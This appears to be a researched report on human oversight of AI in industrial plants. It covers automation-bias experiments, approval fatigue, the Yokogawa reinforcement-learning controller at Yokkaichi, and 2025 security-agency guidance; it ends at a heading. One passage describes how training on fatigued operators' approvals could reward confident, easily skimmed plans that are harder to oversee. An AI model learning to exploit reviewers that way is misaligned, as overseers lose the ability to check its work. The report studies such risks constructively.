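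The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Students with an aid identified nearly all of the first 18 and reported a lower workload than the unaided group, which identified 91%. On the fault the aid got wrong, 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted its diagnosis, despite a warning in the instructions to check it. Of the 14 without an aid, 13 identified that fault correctly. Having to approve the whole plan offered no clear protection, since 5 of the 14 students in the fourth group approved the incorrect plan.

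Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see the mistake. They spent less time on each reading than the students who noticed the mistake, and Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing. These 11 would look like careful reviewers in a plant's audit log that records which screens an operator opened before approving.

The Siemens inspectors who saw only a score overruled their AI too often, while these students overruled theirs too rarely. This may be partly because an inspector can look for a missing component herself, whereas an operator has to notice that several readings are inconsistent with each other to reject a diagnosis.

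Even so, the aid was worth having on these figures. Students diagnosed correctly almost 100% of the time when the aid was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 91% without it. At those rates, the aid would produce more correct diagnoses overall as long as it was wrong less than about one time in five. But that counts every diagnosis equally, and a plant might accept many slow diagnoses to avoid one mistake that overheats a reactor.

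### From students to operators

Students probably gain more from AI advice than experienced operators would, because operators can recognise more faults without help. Operators should also be better at spotting a wrong diagnosis, since automation bias seems weaker among experts working in their own field.

Other differences suggest the opposite. Manzey's students used a working aid for about two hours before it failed, while an operator might approve good recommendations for months. The students also knew that faults were coming, but an operator on a quiet night shift may have little reason to expect one. The operator also has colleagues to consult, phone calls to answer and a production target to meet.

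The studies of qualified operators that Ung summarises are small and concern kinds of help other than recommendations. Eleven operators in an ethylene plant simulator had less work and lost less material with better alarms and more automation, and eight nuclear operators understood the plant better when a system cut the number of alarms. Neither result shows how operators respond to a wrong recommendation that they must approve. The general pattern, that good advice speeds people up and bad advice misleads some of them, probably carries over to plants, but the exact seconds and percentages probably don't.

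A manufacturer can get closer to an answer by testing its own staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran three large experiments with novices, then tested formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator to see whether the findings held. Before connecting the tool, a plant with a training simulator could run a smaller test that mixes a few wrong recommendations in with the right ones.

### Six hours of approvals

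If an AI system makes 120 recommendations in an eight-hour shift and the operator needs three minutes to check each one, checking takes six hours. That leaves two hours for alarms, manual adjustments, phone calls, the shift handover and lunch.

Published guidance on alarms allows a rough comparison. According to Ung, the American standard ANSI/ISA-18.2 defines an alarm flood as more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes, a rate at which the operator can no longer respond properly. The 120 recommendations average only 2.5 every 10 minutes, but each takes three minutes to check, whereas the flood threshold leaves one minute for each alarm. An operator who does nothing else can check at most 20 recommendations an hour. Because the flood threshold marks the point of overload, it is also a poor target for a normal day.

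The operator also has to handle alarms. Ung cites a study of 15 facilities that recorded 60 to 120 alarms an hour in normal operation and 390 to 3,750 in abnormal conditions. Other studies found rates well above the guidelines of EEMUA, a British-based association of equipment users. If one operator received only 60 alarms an hour, or 480 in a shift, the two hours left after the approvals would allow 15 seconds for each.

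Recommendations won't arrive evenly, either. If an upset produces ten recommendations in ten minutes and the operator spends three minutes on each, they will finish the last one about 20 minutes after it appeared. The formaldehyde model predicts only ten minutes ahead, so the last recommendation from a system like that would expire before the operator could approve it.

A manager could shorten the total to two hours by allowing one minute per recommendation. Ung's participants acted in about a minute when the diagnosis was right, but they took two to three minutes when it was wrong, and many still chose the wrong action. One minute may therefore be enough only when the recommendation is correct.

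### Attention and skill

More time doesn't help an operator whose attention has drifted. In the life-support experiment, students opened fewer of the relevant readings as the session went on, although they kept opening about 94% of those needed to confirm the diagnosis. This was reasonable, since the extra readings had never changed the answer. Skipping them is riskier in a plant, where an unfamiliar fault might show up first in a reading that usually adds nothing. Students also checked less thoroughly when the check was harder, completing 98% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91% for the most complex.

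The more accurate an AI is, the less reason operators have to keep checking its recommendations. If one recommendation in a thousand is wrong, an operator who approves 120 a shift will see a wrong one about every eight shifts. That is too rare to keep anyone alert, but it adds up to 24 wrong recommendations over a year of 200 shifts.

At the end of the same experiment, the students went back to working without an aid. Those who had carried out the corrective actions themselves kept the oxygen level within limits better than they had at the start. Those whose aid had carried out the actions did slightly worse than at the start, even though they had approved every plan. Manzey and colleagues call the evidence weak, and two hours is a short time in which to lose a skill, but the result suggests that approving an action doesn't give a person the same practice as carrying it out.

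### The case that oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that such effects reinforce one another. Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", and they begin with approval fatigue. When an agent keeps asking for permission, people learn to give it without reading closely. The agent also does the work that used to teach them what a good decision looks like, so their judgment declines too. Mitchell and colleagues trace this idea to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case it can't handle.

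Operator approvals create a further risk, specific to AI, when a developer treats them as a sign of success and trains the system on them. A tired operator's approvals will then reward plans that are easy to skim and sound confident, which may make the next version harder to oversee. A manufacturer can prevent this by refusing to let the vendor train on its operators' approvals, or by sending only those that a second person has reviewed.

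The claim about fatigue is persuasive, given the workload of a busy shift. The claim about lost judgment is plausible for control rooms but less well established, because much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from programmers, chatbot users and people writing essays. Process operators have also worked alongside automatic controllers for decades, so some loss of manual practice is not new to them. But AI also takes over diagnosis, which conventional control largely left to people.

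Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise a step in a plan already under way. This is a good answer, though it doesn't show that adaptation is impossible. Another objection is that clearer explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues accept that explanations help but point out that no display can remove the fatigue of a long session.

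They also reject the idea that better AI will make human oversight unnecessary, because nobody has yet demonstrated AI that good. That seems right for AI in general. For a particular adjustment in a particular plant, however, a tool may be so much more reliable than a tired reviewer that approval adds little but delay. The manufacturer can then let the AI act without approval of each action, within limits that engineers have set and tested.

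### Making approval worth the operator's time

Mitchell and colleagues propose deciding which actions need approval and keeping people's attention for those. They also suggest grouping related steps so that a person can judge them together. For example, when the nitrogen supply fails, switching to the backup, reducing the pump power and later restoring it form one plan. If 80 of the 120 recommendations are small energy adjustments that can run within fixed limits, and the other 40 form 15 plans, the operator could spend eight minutes on each plan and finish in two hours.

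People seem to prefer this kind of selective checking. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of experts 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 exam answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. An operator can do that only if she has been told what the tool's weaknesses are, so this information is also worth requesting from the vendor.

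Evidence shown beside a recommendation is useful if it makes checking quick. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance on AI, but reduced it when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem from scratch. Adding more data is not enough. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, from Ohio State News, describes a health-care experiment in which people's performance fell sharply when the AI's predictions were badly wrong, even when the data displayed with them did not support the predictions.

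The most helpful evidence is probably whatever would look different if the recommendation were wrong. In the nitrogen example, a failed controller and a failed supply both produce a low flow, but opening the valve by hand restores the flow only if the supply is sound. A screen that displays "flow should rise within 20 seconds; if not, suspect the supply" gives the operator a test she can carry out, which a confidence figure of 90% does not. The screen should also show which step of the written procedure the recommendation replaces, so that she doesn't have to reconcile the two during an upset. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, observe that researchers have discussed such presentation questions far less than diagnostic accuracy.

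Another option is to have operators record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. It takes time, so it works better for decisions that can wait, such as whether a noisy compressor can run until the weekend, than for urgent ones, such as how to respond to falling tank pressure.

Practice without the AI is the main protection against loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task unaided. In a plant, operators could diagnose minor faults themselves during stable periods and practise serious upsets on a simulator. The drills should include cases where the AI gives a wrong diagnosis as well as cases where it gives none. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained some of their 24 participants with an aid that occasionally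 failed to raise an alarm. These participants later monitored the plant more carefully for missed alarms but were no less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. This is safer in the simulator, because a live plant would need a reliable way to stop an approved error from reaching a valve. They also propose tracking whether review times fall while the approval rate stays the same. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behavior to improve their figures. For example, operators who learn that the figures count in their appraisals can simply leave each recommendation open for three minutes before pressing "approve".

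## A chemical plant where AI adjusts the valves itself

A plant can also let AI make adjustments without an operator approving each one. At a synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, an AI system has set two valves on a distillation column since 2022. It runs in closed loop, and operators only monitor it. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, supplied the AI. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022, when JSR sold its rubber business, which became ENEOS Materials. Nearly all public information about the case comes from these companies.

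### Two valves on a distillation column

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Distillation separates liquids by heating them until the one with the lower boiling point turns to vapour. Here the boiling points are close together, so a small change in the heat or in the level of liquid in the column can spoil the product. The two valves control how much waste heat reaches the column. Using waste heat saves steam, but using as much as possible makes the liquid level harder to keep steady, and a sudden rain shower can upset the balance.

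Most automatic control in such plants is PID control. A PID controller compares a reading with its target and corrects according to the size of the error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. According to Yokogawa (2022), this works poorly when several disturbances arrive together or the target keeps changing. Advanced process control (APC) uses a mathematical model to predict the process and sends new targets to the PID controllers. Keiichiro Kobuchi, who proposed the project, says that a process as changeable as this one can require too many complicated models, in his slides on Yokogawa's AI and energy saving, *YOKOGAWAのAI技術と省エネルギー* (小渕, 2025).

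The plant had tried PID and APC on these valves, but neither worked, so operators set the valves by hand, day and night. The AI took over this manual job. Both methods still control other parts of the column, and Kobuchi stresses that the AI does not replace them.

### Learning in a simulator

The AI uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score called the reward. In each trial, it takes in readings from the process, chooses valve positions, and receives new readings and a reward. It gradually forms a policy, a rule for choosing valve positions based on the readings, and adjusts it to raise the total reward over time. Because later rewards also count, using extra steam now can be worthwhile if it prevents a larger correction in 20 minutes.

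Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. It builds on dynamic policy programming, which keeps each new policy close to the last so that one misleading trial can't change the policy much. Before approaching JSR, Yokogawa tried FKDPP on three connected water tanks with artificial disturbances and on a simulation of an entire vinyl acetate plant.

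Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara institute, says reward design is the key to reinforcement learning. The companies' announcements don't include the formula they used, so this example uses an invented one. Suppose the AI loses one point for each percentage point the level is off target, and *k* points for each tonne of steam used per hour. Policy A keeps the level within 1 percentage point of the target and uses 5 tonnes an hour. Policy B lets the level drift by 4 percentage points and uses 3 tonnes an hour.

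| | Policy A loses | Policy B loses | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 4 + 3 = 7 | A |
| *k* = 2 | 1 + 10 = 11 | 4 + 6 = 10 | B |

An engineer changed one number, and the AI now lets the level drift. If a drift of 4 points harms the product, the AI will still allow it unless somebody has included product quality in the reward.

Yokogawa built a simulated column from the plant's design information and trained the AI there, where its mistakes couldn't harm the plant. The companies then used past operating data to check whether the policy was stable and what it did when problems had occurred. This check was limited because the data show only how the column responded to the operators' valve movements, not how it would have responded to different ones.

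In the next check, the AI proposed valve positions from live readings and operators entered them by hand. The companies assessed stability, product quality and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the proposals. This was advisory mode under favourable conditions, because it was temporary and the reviewers had run these valves themselves. Still, the AI sometimes makes moves the staff would never have thought of, so a veteran might object to a good move because it was unfamiliar.

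After about 17 months of preparation, the AI controlled the valves for 35 days, starting on 17 January 2022. It seems to have learned beforehand rather than by experimenting on the real column, since the companies describe a finished control model that engineers later revised.

### Limits and ways back to manual control

A plant can restrict a controller's actions by limiting how far and how fast a valve may move. Suppose a valve must stay between 20% and 60% open and may move by at most 2 percentage points a minute. If the AI wrongly orders it from 40% to 90%, the valve will take ten minutes to reach 60% and then stop, which gives an operator time to notice. The companies' announcements give no such limits for the Yokkaichi valves, but they do give a range for the result. The AI keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the plant would like to narrow that to 2%.

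The plant kept its safety functions outside the AI. Yokogawa's CENTUM VP control system, which already ran the plant, has interlocks and works with separate emergency shutdown and fire protection systems. A bad policy could therefore waste steam or spoil butadiene, but should cause an accident only if these protections also failed.

That depends on the two not sharing a sensor. The AI, the level alarm and the operator's screen might all use the same false reading if the level sensor stuck at its target value while rain cooled the column. A separate level switch connected to the shutdown system would still work.

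In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an interview with the production team, one employee says staff can also switch the AI off when there is trouble and return to the plant's usual control system. Under that system, though, operators had to set these two valves by hand. The plant would be wise to schedule some manual shifts, especially as ENEOS mentions the retirement of experienced staff as a problem for the industry.

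During the 35 days, several operators phoned a member of the team to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in unexpected ways. They were able to stop it but apparently weren't sure they were allowed to. A slowly drifting level may leave time for a phone call, but a faster process might not. A manufacturer should tell operators before start-up that they may stop the AI without asking, and list the conditions in which they must stop it.

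### The reported results

According to Yokogawa, all the column's products met the specification during the 35 days, and people essentially only had to monitor it. The AI resumed operation after a maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS Materials officially adopted it in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI ran without problems for almost a year, while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C, and used 40% less steam than manual control.

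According to a footnote, the 40% applies only to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that steam were 10 of every 100 tonnes the column consumed, the saving would be 4 tonnes. The companies give no tonnage, so the saving for the whole plant could be large or small.

They also report that the same AI model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. However, the interview page describes a new, more stable version, revised with data from the plant, that started in April 2022. Both accounts can be true if the old version would also have worked. But in that case, most of the year's record comes from the revised model, so the record is weaker evidence that a model can keep working without revision after the plant changes.

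A trouble-free year is good evidence about everyday operation but weak evidence about rare failures. If serious control failures occur at random an average of λ times a year, the chance of a year with none is *e*^(−λ). Even at three failures a year, this chance is 5%, so one clean year rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three. If an independent safety function failed one time in a hundred, three control failures a year would lead to harm about once in 33 years. The plant still needs that safety function, even though one of its employees rates the AI's reliability at 100%.

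In November 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that an independent panel of engineers had given FKDPP a Vaaler Award, an American prize for innovation in the chemical industry. The award is a sign of professional respect, but it does not replace publishing the operating data.

### Fadhili and Evonik

Aramco, the Saudi oil company, has installed the same algorithm at its Fadhili gas plant, where several AI agents control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. The unit washes the gas with amine, a liquid that absorbs the acid gases, and then heats the amine with steam so that it can be reused. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* dates the announcement to 29 October 2025.

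Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports that the plant used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, and needed far fewer manual interventions. These figures are preliminary. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that a detailed evaluation was still under way when the companies announced the project.

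Fadhili is a harder test than Yokkaichi because one agent's correction can disturb a section that another controls. Yokogawa introduced the agents one section at a time and kept the plant's interlocks. It first had to build a detailed simulator of the plant, so Engineer Live's description of the method as needing no predefined model is true only in a narrow sense. Agents trained in the simulator can learn its mistakes.

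The German company Evonik Oxeno uses AI for a similar job, separating 1-butene from a mixture of related chemicals by distillation, but operators review the AI's recommendations before changing anything. The models draw on more than a million simulations to recommend operating conditions. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam consumption fell by an average of 6% after operators received the recommendations on a dashboard in late 2024. Evonik is now working on sending the results to the control system automatically.

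| Site | Who sets the equipment | Reported saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi | AI | 40% less steam | Steam used to hold the level under manual control |
| Fadhili | Several AI agents | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | No baseline given |
| Evonik, 1-butene | Operators, after reviewing AI advice | 6% less steam | Daily use before the dashboard |

The percentages in the table refer to different quantities, so they don't show that closed loop saves seven times as much steam as advice. Evonik's result suggests that a plant can save energy while its operators keep the final say. Measuring what closed loop adds would require running the same AI both ways on the same equipment. Yokkaichi did this, in effect, but the companies published no steam figure for the stage in which operators entered the AI's values by hand.

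### What people decided before the AI ran

JSR chose the problem, supplied the plant information, judged whether the AI was safe and valid, and considered what protection a live run would need. Yokogawa planned and built the AI system. Before the AI moved a valve, people had therefore decided what it should achieve, how much steam a steadier level was worth, whether the policy was good enough and what to do if the AI malfunctioned.

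These decisions affect many more valve movements than an operator's approval does. If an engineer gives steam too much weight in the reward, the error affects every later movement, and no single movement will look wrong. An operator who wrongly approves one valve position has made only one mistake, which the next reading may reveal.

Such decisions need their own review, and this project had one. A March 2021 summary from Japan's fire and disaster agency, FDMA (2021), published ten months before the live run, lists the project among seven examples of AI reliability assessment. The assessments followed national guidelines for AI in plant safety. According to FDMA's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, the revised version clarifies how the guidelines relate to established methods such as HAZOP, in which a team asks what would happen if a flow, temperature or pressure in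 the plant departed from its intended value.

Kobuchi and Masataka Masutani, who was in charge of production technology at JSR, had both served on the committee that wrote the guidelines. They presumably understood the guidelines very well, but another plant might want a reviewer with less stake in the project's success.

### If an operator had to approve every movement

The companies don't report how often the AI adjusts the valves. Suppose it sets each of the two valves once a minute, which makes 100,800 settings in 35 days. At three minutes per check, the plant would need six operators on duty around the clock just to check settings. At ten seconds per check, the work would take one person eight hours a day, and ten seconds is hardly enough to consider how the valves affect each other.

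Waiting for approval can also make control worse. By the time an operator agrees to a correction, the level may already be recovering, and the correction then pushes it too far the other way.

The AI is also more consistent than operators working in shifts, because a fixed policy always responds to the same readings in the same way. It can coordinate both valves at once, which the production team says a person can't do. But if the policy is wrong for some condition, it will be wrong every time that condition occurs, whereas one operator may correct another's habit.

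People have an advantage over the AI in situations nobody foresaw. An operator may know that a maintenance crew is hosing down pipework next to the column, which no sensor detects. Yokogawa claims only that its AI can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent". But asking the operator to approve each valve movement makes poor use of what they know, because a proposed position of 43% looks much like the previous 41%. It would be even easier to approve without checking than the wrong diagnosis in the life-support experiment. An operator who watches the whole column and can stop the AI is more likely to notice the crew, at least while they stay attentive.

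### The argument for closed-loop AI

Factories already let PID controllers, a technology dating from 1922, adjust valves without anyone approving each movement. Engineers test the controller and provide separate protection, and an operator intervenes when something looks wrong. If a learned policy passes equally demanding tests and has the same protection, the fact that it was learned is a weak reason to make someone approve every output.

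The AI should also be compared with the plant's actual operators, who were setting two valves by hand at all hours, with frequent interruptions from the weather. Yokogawa lists fewer input errors and less mental stress among the safety benefits, and both are plausible. Requiring operators to approve the AI's adjustments would have brought back much of that work and made it duller.

Human effort can also achieve more before start-up. Engineers can test a policy in a thousand simulated rainstorms, including some worse than any operator has seen, and change it before using it in the plant. For the cost of six people checking valve positions around the clock, a manufacturer could pay for a lot of this testing.

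The main objection is that a learned policy is harder to understand than a PID controller, which has three settings and a response that an engineer can predict. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among FKDPP's benefits, but the operators who phoned during the test evidently had trouble anticipating what the controller would do. Simulation testing can compensate for this only under the conditions it covers.

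For the Yokkaichi column, the case for closed-loop control is still stronger than the case against it. Most control errors there would cause a drifting level, wasted steam or butadiene that fails its specification, and the plant has other protection against accidents. The case is much weaker where a wrong valve movement does serious harm within seconds, or where no independent function can prevent that harm. Human approval of each movement wouldn't make such a process safe either, because a person would be too slow.

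### From one column to a standard feature

Yokkaichi had advantages that other plants may lack. It had design information good enough to build a simulator, and its operators could judge the AI because they had done the same work themselves. The plant already used Yokogawa's control system, and Yokogawa staff commented daily on the data the plant sent. A government programme subsidised the test. ENEOS employees want to use the AI next on polymerisation, in which small molecules join into the long chains that make up rubber, and they expect this to be difficult.

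The technology is nevertheless becoming much easier to buy. Yokogawa (2026) made its AI functions a standard part of CENTUM R7.02, on sale since 19 November. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), the AI now runs as a block inside the controller, and operators follow it on their usual screens, much as they would a PID loop. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, and their owners will no longer need a separate integration project to use AI control.

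The new version also has an AI function that estimates a product's concentration or quality from temperatures, pressures and flows. If a plant uses these estimates to guide the AI that moves the valves, any error in them will affect the valves directly, so the plant should keep comparing the estimates with laboratory samples.

Le Fil IA reports that the plant evaluates the trained model before start-up. At Yokkaichi this took months, and for part of that time veteran operators entered the AI's values by hand. Buyers may be tempted to shorten this stage when the function is already in the controller. The familiar display could also lead operators to expect the AI to behave like a PID loop, so they should see some of its stranger valve movements in a simulator before encountering them in the plant.

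## The 2025 security agencies' guidance on AI in industrial control

On 3 December 2025, nine security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI in operational technology. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre led the work. A manufacturer can consult the guidance before switching on an AI function already built into its control system.

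### Which factories it covers

The guidance is voluntary and does not override existing law. The agencies address it to "owners and operators" of critical infrastructure but don't list which organisations this includes.

Each country draws up its own list of critical infrastructure sectors. The American list has 16, including critical manufacturing, which covers makers of primary metals, machinery, electrical equipment and transport equipment. Chemical plants and food factories belong to other sectors on the list. A synthetic-rubber plant in the US would therefore count, but a flat-glass works probably wouldn't. The packaging line with the conveyor would count if its pouches held soup, but probably not if they held potting compost. The guidance is voluntary, so factories outside the listed sectors can also follow it.

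The guidance's named contributors include the oil company BP, the network supplier Cisco and four cybersecurity companies, but no maker of factory controllers. That may be one reason the agencies ask so much of vendors.

### How far AI may control equipment

The agencies advise owners to "limit active control" of equipment by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and latency, the delay before a system responds. The latency concern makes sense if the AI proposes only occasional changes, such as a new target temperature, and a conventional controller makes the fast corrections. Otherwise it seems an odd reason, since a person is usually slower than the AI.

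The guidance limits active control by AI but doesn't forbid it. The US National Security Agency's summary of the guidance (NSA, 2025) recommends a human in the loop for "critical decisions". On that reading, an owner could run a distillation column in closed loop, as the Yokkaichi plant does, if it had good grounds for treating the valve movements as non-critical. But the agencies don't define a critical decision. One owner might include only decisions that could injure someone, while another might also include those that could stop production.

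The agencies are firmer about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they can invent plausible but false information. In the guidance, "safety" always refers to physical harm to people or property. A language model should therefore not decide, for example, whether a press may close while its guard is open.

It is less clear whether this advice covers a model that drafts the guard's interlock code for an engineer to approve. The engineer formally makes the decision, but if the model omits the interlock and she doesn't notice, nobody has decided to leave it out. An owner can avoid this by having someone list the required interlocks before the model writes any code.

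Marcus Fowler heads Darktrace Federal, part of a company that contributed to the guidance. In SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, he describes the advice as caution about "LLM-first approaches" to safety decisions. His wording is milder than the agencies' because it could allow a language model in a supporting role.

### Passive and active tools

How a person should be involved depends on whether the tool is passive or active. A passive tool gives advice, which can go through the plant's existing change management, the procedure for altering equipment or settings. Typically, someone requests the change in writing, other staff assess and approve it, and the plant tests it, records it and keeps a way to undo it. For the proposed conveyor speed of 9.5 metres a minute, this could give the shift supervisor a chance to mention the trainee. But the procedure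 can take days, so it suits a few changes a week, not 120 recommendations a shift.

An active AI tool influences control directly, and the agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI updates the control logic, they recommend building in points where a person must intervene. For example, a safety threshold might stop the AI from raising a target temperature above 80°C without a person's approval. A second sensor might reveal that the level reading the AI uses has stuck. A change of state, such as a line going from production to cleaning, might suspend the AI until an operator confirms that nobody is inside the guards. Read literally, this advice covers AI that rewrites a program but perhaps not AI that moves a valve, although both can go wrong before anyone notices.

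Many owners don't know whether their AI tools can write to control systems. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports on a survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Of the AI systems in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, most of them through a cloud connection. Respondents were unsure about another 26%. Such a system typically combines an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment, and according to the survey report no single party documents whether the combination can send commands. An owner that can't get a clear answer from its suppliers should treat the tool as able to send commands.

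Michael Hoffman, who wrote the survey report, recommends more specific checks between the AI and the controller than the guidance does. These checks reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast a value may change and flag anything outside the normal operating range. He also recommends requiring a person to approve changes that affect safety. The limits on values and on their rate of change run automatically, which leaves people more time for unusual and dangerous changes.

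### How quickly a person must act

The agencies do not specify how quickly a person must be able to intervene. They discuss whether AI can meet a plant's timing requirements, but not whether the person can. Although no single time limit would suit both a warehouse conveyor and a reactor, the agencies could have asked each owner to calculate one.

The time an operator has to respond is the gap between the alarm setting and the danger limit, divided by how fast the process can change. Suppose an AI tool controls the temperature of a vessel. An alarm sounds at 85°C, a safety function shuts the process down at 95°C, and the temperature can rise by 2°C a minute. The operator has five minutes. If it takes one minute to notice the alarm, three to work out what is wrong and two for extra cooling to take effect, the plant will shut down before the correction works. Three minutes for the diagnosis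 is realistic, since participants in Ung's experiment took more than two minutes to act when the AI's diagnosis was wrong.

The owner could set the alarm at 80°C, which allows seven and a half minutes but will produce more false alarms. The agencies warn that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. Or the owner could limit the AI to heating the vessel by at most 1°C a minute, which allows ten minutes if the AI is causing the rise. If no such change leaves enough time, adding a human in the loop won't prevent the shutdown.

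The guidance also does not address how many recommendations one person may handle. The agencies list keeping people trained for an emergency as a benefit of human oversight, but the life-support experiment suggested that approving recommendations alone may not do this.

### What owners should demand of vendors

Vendors' contracts require customers to review output, and the agencies in turn tell customers what to require of vendors.

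| What to demand | Why the owner needs it |
|---|---|
| Details of the AI features in a product and where their models run | Nobody can oversee a feature they don't know about |
| Notice of signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action | Staff at one plant rarely hear about errors at another |
| A policy on where plant data go and whether the vendor may train on them | The owner can't otherwise control who learns about its process |
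| Operation on site, or without a constant internet connection | The tool may otherwise fail when the connection does |
| Control over when AI features are on or off | A person who finds a fault must be able to stop the tool |

For the first demand, the agencies recommend asking for a software bill of materials, which lists the software's components. The list can show that a controller contains a model from a company the owner has never heard of, but not whether the model gives good advice.

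A reviewer can't make up for a vendor's failure to report a flaw by being more careful. Suppose a vendor learns from one customer that its forecasts miss bearing wear in generators running at half load. An engineer at another plant has been approving the same kind of forecast for a year, and the bad ones look just like the good ones. Without a warning, she may not learn of the flaw until a generator fails.

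The demand for notice needs more detail before it goes into a contract. A language model gives some bad answers every day, so a vendor that reported every sign of improper advice would overwhelm its customers with notices, while one that waited for proof might send almost none. The agencies also set no deadline. An owner could ask for notice within five working days of any error that could injure someone, damage equipment or recur at other plants.

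Data policy matters partly because attackers can use the data a vendor stores. Network and logic diagrams remain useful to attackers for years. A pressure reading usually loses its value much sooner, but the agencies warn that a model trained on such readings may retain patterns from them longer.

Disabling an AI feature may disrupt other functions that depend on it. For example, if one AI estimates product quality and a second uses that estimate to move the valves, switching off the first leaves the second without an input. The agencies therefore advise owners to list their AI components and everything that relies on them. Owners would also be wise to test the off switch during a planned shutdown, before they need it in an emergency.

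An owner also needs bargaining power to get these terms. In another SANS survey, 58% of respondents expected to stop operating within a year if they lost their main automation vendor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*. A factory that dependent can hardly threaten to buy elsewhere. Contracts were also still inadequate a year after the guidance. In November 2026, NIST published the findings of a workshop of more than 400 participants, which identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

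### Forecasting generator failures

In the agencies' fictional example, an owner wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. The owner first decides whether it needs AI at all, since a simple vibration alarm might be enough. If it does need AI, it identifies the people affected, including the team that schedules maintenance and the technicians who do it, and checks that it has past sensor readings and repair records. It also requires that the tool's data collection use at most 80% of the network's bandwidth, and that false alarms be rare and come with enough context to act on.

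The owner then sets the criteria for success. In the example, these include the 25% cut in downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness, a standard measure that combines availability, speed and quality.

The agencies advise testing a system on separate infrastructure, then on realistic equipment outside production, and finally in the plant. In production, the tool in their example can read plant data but can't write to the control system. Somebody still has to decide how to respond to its warnings, and those decisions can determine whether the tool meets its targets.

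Suppose the owner has 20 generators that suffer five failures a year in total, each causing 40 hours of downtime. The tool checks each generator weekly, for a total of 1,040 checks a year. It predicts four of the five failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks, about ten a year. A planned repair takes 8 hours.

| Response to the 14 warnings | Planned repairs | Failures | Downtime | Change |
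|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI tool | 0 | 5 | 200 hours | – |
| Repair after every warning | 14 | 1 | 152 hours | −24% |
| Technician checks first and dismisses 8 false alarms | 6 | 1 | 88 hours | −56% |
| As above, but also dismisses 1 real warning | 5 | 2 | 120 hours | −40% |

An owner that trusts every warning narrowly misses the 25% target, even though the false alarm rate sounds low. A technician who checks the machine first makes the tool far more useful, even if she occasionally dismisses a real warning. This assumes she can check the generator while it is running. The agencies recommend training staff to make this kind of check with their own senses or separate measurements of vibration, temperature or voltage. Human review suits this case because the technician has a month to do it and brings evidence that the tool may not have.

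One year's downtime figures won't show whether the tool works. If failures occur independently and average five a year, chance alone will produce three or fewer in about one year out of four. The owner should also have technicians examine each part they remove to see whether it was wearing out, because otherwise any early replacement can be mistaken for a prevented failure.

The agencies suggest monitoring the tool with statistical process control, which flags values far outside their usual range. If the tool normally predicts five to nine hours of downtime a month for a generator and then predicts 60, either the generator or the model has a problem, and someone must find out which. A model that gets slightly worse each month could stay within the range, so forecasts must still be compared with what technicians find.

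The example also calls for a timestamped log of the tool's inputs and outputs. It doesn't mention recording what the technician decided and why. Change management would normally record that for a repair, but probably not for a warning she dismissed.

The last decision is when to stop using the tool. The agencies recommend setting thresholds for going back to a system without AI. Here, the owner might return to servicing generators at fixed intervals if the tool misses two failures in six months. The owner can switch back quickly only if it has kept the old schedule up to date.

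### When manual operation is the fallback

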